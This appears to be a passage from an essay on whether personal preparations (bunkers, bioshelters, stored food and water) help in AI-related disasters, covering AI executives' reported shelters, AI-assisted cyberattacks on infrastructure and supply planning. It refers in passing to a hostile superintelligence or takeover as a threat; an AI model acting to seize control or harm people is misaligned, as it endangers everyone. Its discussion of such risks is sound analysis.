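One user's rating of the scarf claim differed from everyone else's by about 80 percentage points. This user accepted that living off Earth would give essentially no protection from a hostile AI, but hoped that a large, well-established colony might make the first superintelligence safer. The user argued that settlers who had each paid half a million dollars to go would be unusually capable and could design their institutions from scratch. They might therefore cooperate on safety better than rival companies on Earth, and might even build the first self-improving AI themselves.

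Others answered that talented people could get most of these benefits by moving to another country and that the people best at designing AI might not want to live on Mars. The dissenter also conceded a 96% chance that there were much better ways to reduce the risk from AI and a 77% chance that colonies would not be established in time.

These percentages are the opinions of a handful of people who chose to join an online discussion, and they have much less support than the tournament's. The dissenter's 77% may also have been too low, since it left a 23% chance that a colony would be ready before the AI.

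## Who is preparing, and which AI disasters their supplies would help with

Some people who work on AI have spent money preparing to survive an AI disaster, which is probably better evidence of their beliefs than a rating on a website. But reporters have confirmed only some of these stories, and most of the confirmed preparations would help with disasters other than a hostile superintelligence.

### What AI executives own

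Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described his supplies to The New Yorker in 2016. Harrison Dupré quotes the list: guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli military gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. According to The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023), he was thinking of super-contagious viruses, nuclear war and AI "that attacks us".

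The supplies on the list would help more with nuclear fallout or a virus than with a hostile AI. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid gland from the radioactive iodine in fallout. Antibiotics treat the bacterial infections that can follow a viral one, though they don't kill the virus. Gold might buy food if the banks closed. Nothing on the list would do much against an AI, and Altman has more or less said so. When an interviewer asked him in October 2023 whether he had a bunker, he said he had "structures" but would not call them a bunker. Business Insider reports that he then called the question ridiculous, because "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong".

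The trailer for *Artificial*, a film about OpenAI, shows Altman walking through a shelter with weapons behind glass. NDTV notes that there is no credible public evidence that he owns one.

According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they were definitely going to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that going into it would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) retells the story. In Futurism's *Hunker Down*, a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, so the plan can't have been widely known. Sutskever has since left OpenAI, and there is no public sign that anyone built the bunker.

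Sutskever's stated reason for the bunker was that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who built it would need protection. People nonetheless often repeat the remark as proof that he planned to hide from his own invention. A bunker might protect the scientists from a foreign raid or from rioters for a while. It would be less use against the American government, which could wait outside, and it would not protect the data centres where the AI was running. One researcher at the meeting told Hao that Sutskever was among those who expected AGI to bring "a rapture", so he may also have had other dangers in mind.

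Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has the best-documented shelter. Planning documents for his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, obtained by WIRED and summarised by NDTV, describe about 5,000 square feet of underground space with a tunnel to the main houses, an escape hatch and a metal door filled with concrete. The estate also has its own water supply and food production. Zuckerberg calls the underground space a "little shelter". It would be useful in a hurricane, so it is weak evidence of what he expects from AI.

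The evidence for other billionaires' bunkers is weaker. The investor Peter Thiel has a New Zealand passport and owns property in the country, but nobody has established that he has a secret underground complex there. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought two mansions on a Miami island nicknamed "Billionaire Bunker", but there is no credible evidence of a shelter under either.

The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reports that some Anthropic employees have been looking at remote properties for private refuges, but doesn't say how many or whether any have bought one. It also describes court filings showing that foundations linked to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru to build shelters for a disaster that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. They never carried out the plan.

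### The market for bunkers and bioshelters

AI did not create the market for luxury bunkers. Business Insider reports that one seller, Rising S, took orders for 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the five years before 2021, all before ChatGPT existed. In 2023 Ron Hubbard, whose company Atlas Survival Shelters sells the bunkers described earlier, told The Atlantic that he could not remember any customer mentioning AI. His typical buyer was a 60-year-old man who had just sold his business for $30 million and was worried about nuclear war, meteors or the Yellowstone volcano. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hubbard's phone rang every 45 seconds for about two weeks.

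Bioshelters are a newer product. Fønix sells ready-made ones for about $39,000, roughly four times what Henry, the researcher with the grow tent, expected to spend. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear* asks whether experts who predict a catastrophe and also offer to sell shelters are trading in fear. Such experts have a reason to exaggerate, but the bioshelter maker Ulrik Horn is fairly frank about his product's limits in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*. He designed it for mirror bacteria, not AI, and calls shelters a desperate, last-minute effort. The $10,000 in the title is per person and leaves out labour. His materials add up to $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 each.

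Horn wants at most a 1% chance that even one microbe gets through his filters in a year, which is a very demanding target. He assumes air as full of microbes as a severe dust storm, with ten million in every cubic metre, so the filters would have to remove about a trillion microbes a year from the air for four people. To meet his target, they could let through no more than one in 100 trillion. Los Alamos National Laboratory once tested filters in series for plutonium dust, and they let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst. At the average rate, about one microbe a year would reach the four people, and at the worst rate, about 100 would.

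Horn is fairly certain that better filtering could close this gap, and it probably could, but he has found no comparable test of the pressurised tent itself. An ordinary pandemic would demand far less of the tent. Horn expects customers to set it up inside a garage or barn, because a gust of wind could push outside air in. He also hopes the government will keep power station workers alive so that the fans keep running.

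### What a purchase shows about its buyer

Buying a shelter can make sense even for someone who thinks they will probably never need it. Suppose a man with $10 billion would give up all of it to avoid certain death. He should then pay about $10 million to remove a one in 1,000 chance of dying. A bunker at that price is worth buying if he thinks it has about a one in 1,000 chance of saving his life, whatever the danger. Someone with $500,000 who spends $10,000 on a tent would need to think the chance was about 2%. So people who are much less worried about AI than Henry could reasonably buy the same tent.

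Quitting a job is often stronger evidence of sincere worry than stockpiling, because the person loses a salary and gains no protection. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Robert O'Callahan left Google DeepMind the same month as Coxon resigned, because he did not think making AI cheaper and faster was good for people at the moment.

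None of this is evidence that shelters work. Nobody has tried one against a superintelligence, so buyers can't have learned from experience, and knowing how to train an AI doesn't teach someone how to build a shelter. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think shelters are useless against it. Yudkowsky told The Atlantic in 2023 that an elaborate bunker, even one on Mars, would not help "the tiniest bit" in any superintelligence disaster he considers realistic. He added that nobody he would consider knowledgeable about AI was preparing for doomsday. Henry and the Anthropic employees suggest that this is no longer true, unless Yudkowsky would not count them as knowledgeable.

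Some purchases may not be based on any serious forecast. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who has advised very rich people on their bunkers, suspects that many of them want a self-sufficient private island and use the apocalypse as an excuse to build one.

### Attacks on power, water and payments

Supplies are much more useful in a disaster that people can repair, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. In late 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using AI tools for several stages of a break-in, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that these campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The warning followed break-ins at the Department of Agriculture, an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks.

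Much of what the FBI described was theft, and stored food doesn't help when a database is stolen, but some attacks also stop services from working. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that attacks using autonomous tools had risen noticeably since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* quotes the agency as saying that some services became unavailable. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used programs that companies normally run to test their own defences, some of which are free to download. The attackers relied on old weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, but a tool can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

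The NCSC forecasts that by 2028 criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware to hold part of Britain's critical infrastructure to ransom, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* explains that energy companies still run old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. In the United States, hacks linked to Iran affected water systems in 2026, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026). When the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, launched the review, he spoke of a day when "food isn't on the shelves" and the lights are off. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* shows that he was urging managers to fix their computer systems, not telling families to stockpile.

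Past cyberattacks on essential services have mostly caused short disruptions. Hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the switches by hand. In May 2021 an attack on the operator of the Colonial Pipeline stopped much of the fuel supply to the eastern United States for about five days, and panic buying made the shortage worse. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for weeks, but workers at its suppliers still had running water and open shops, so savings would have helped them more than tinned food.

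AI could lengthen these disruptions by letting attackers hit many places at once. Suppose a country has enough specialists to repair ten water companies at a time, and each repair takes three days. If hackers disable ten companies, everyone has water again after three days. If they disable 100, the last customers wait 30 days, even though each attack is no worse. Physical damage could take even longer to repair. For example, manufacturers build large electrical transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

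### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide after a communications failure. Microsoft's email service also had problems, and the bank JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its own disruption. According to IBTimes UK's *JD Vance Says 'No Crisis' Is Coming*, the Secretary of Homeland Security found no evidence of a connected cyberattack and suggested that ageing systems and technology upgrades had contributed. The Director of National Intelligence saw no sign of coordinated or state-sponsored activity. The FAA was looking into a flood of data at two sites, one of them a radio outpost in Arkansas with a new router, but had not found the cause.

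So these outages are not evidence of an AI attack. They show that systems can fail without one, and a household without power or cash has the same needs whatever the cause. They also show a problem with relying on a distant refuge, because a similar failure could stop someone from flying to Big Sur on the day they want to leave.

Online rumours linked a test of the national emergency alert system on 17 November to a coming 90-day blackout, though the test was due to last about one minute. The 90-day figure probably came from a real plan, reported by Fox News Digital in October, to prepare major American military bases to operate for up to 90 days without outside support. The plan was meant to keep the armed forces working if supplies failed, and it included no prediction that they would. By 15 November, 21 of the 26 generators on the retailer Costco's website had sold out.

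On 16 November a Fox News host asked Vice President JD Vance whether Americans should prepare. IBTimes UK's *'We Don't See a Crisis Coming Down'* reports that Vance saw no need for shelters or emergency supplies, though he defended the military's preparations as "basic good government". It was reasonable to tell people they didn't need bunkers, but less sensible to tell them not to store water, because a few bottles are worth having even if no crisis is coming. Britain's three-day kit also includes medication, a torch and a battery or wind-up radio, and households can collect it gradually. Buying it before a scare also leaves more on the shelves for everyone else when one comes.

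### How long different stores would last

The amounts below are for one person and assume three litres of drinking water and 2,000 calories a day, with all the calories from dry rice.

| Store | Water | Rice | Long enough for | Too short for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9 litres | 1.7 kg | a failed payment system, a brief power cut, most attacks so far | weeks of repairs after many attacks at once |
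| 90 days | 270 litres | 50 kg | a month without running water, damage that engineers can work around | a year's wait for a vaccine or a transformer |
| 3 years | 3,285 litres | 610 kg | most pandemics, two failed harvests | germs that persist outdoors, or a takeover |

Three days of supplies fit in a cupboard. Ninety days of water for a family of four weighs more than a tonne, and three years' worth weighs 13 tonnes, so for a supply that long a family needs a well or a good filter rather than bottles. Rice also needs clean water and a way to cook it, so tins are better for a short power cut.

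How much to store depends on how likely and how bad each kind of disruption would be. Supplies for three days cost little and cover the most common failures. Supplies for another 87 days would help in a much rarer disaster, but for most of that time a household would also need working sewers, medicines and neighbours who were not desperate. Military bases can plan for 90 days partly because they have guards, doctors and engineers. A household with three months of food on a street where everyone else had three days' worth would soon have to decide whether to share it.

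Different failures also call for different supplies. If card payments stop, small banknotes are more useful than Altman's gold, because a grocer can't give change for a gold bar. If phone networks fail, a radio lets people hear official instructions. Someone who depends on refrigerated medicine may need backup power most. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios* points out that a tornado shelter in a cellar is no use in a flood, and that nobody can predict how a runaway AI would affect one household. It therefore recommends only water, food, blankets and torches, which people need in almost any emergency.

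### Whether an escape plan makes AI builders careless

Rushkoff's main objection to private bunkers is their effect on their owners. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, he says that the very rich have come to define winning as earning enough money to protect themselves from the damage they cause by earning it. He compares this to building a car fast enough to escape its own exhaust. With AI, the worry is that executives who have a refuge will take risks they would refuse if they had to live with the results like everyone else.

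A refuge can only weaken an executive's personal reason for caution if he believes it would work. Altman says his would not help if AGI goes wrong, so in that case he has as much to lose as anyone. But a refuge might well protect him from a lesser disaster. Suppose that releasing a model early adds a 1% chance that everyone dies in a takeover and a 1% chance that everyone without a shelter dies in an engineered pandemic. The public faces an extra risk of about 2%. An executive with a perfect bioshelter faces only 1%, so the shelter halves his personal reason to delay the release. These numbers are invented, but Rushkoff's objection seems strongest for the disasters in which shelters work best.

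It is hard to test whether real executives behave this way, because only a few people run leading AI companies, all of them are rich enough to leave if they want to, and money and competition already give them strong reasons to hurry. In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the United Nations Security Council for an American-led coalition to set safety standards, which one would not expect from people who felt safe. They also kept building more capable AI. Both actions would make sense even if Altman had never bought a gas mask, so we can't infer from them whether his preparations affected his decisions.

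The objection is much weaker for ordinary people. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* argues that preparing is useful only in cases between everyone dying and life going on as normal, such as cyberattacks and pandemics. It recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on supplies, then going back to helping prevent the disaster. That seems about right, since few people would become careless about AI because they had stored some supplies, and dealing with the practical worry may make it easier to concentrate on prevention.

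A remote property takes more money and attention. If an AI began to behave dangerously, AI company employees who had such a refuge would also have to choose between staying to help and leaving while they still could. Some of the people best able to shut the AI down might leave.
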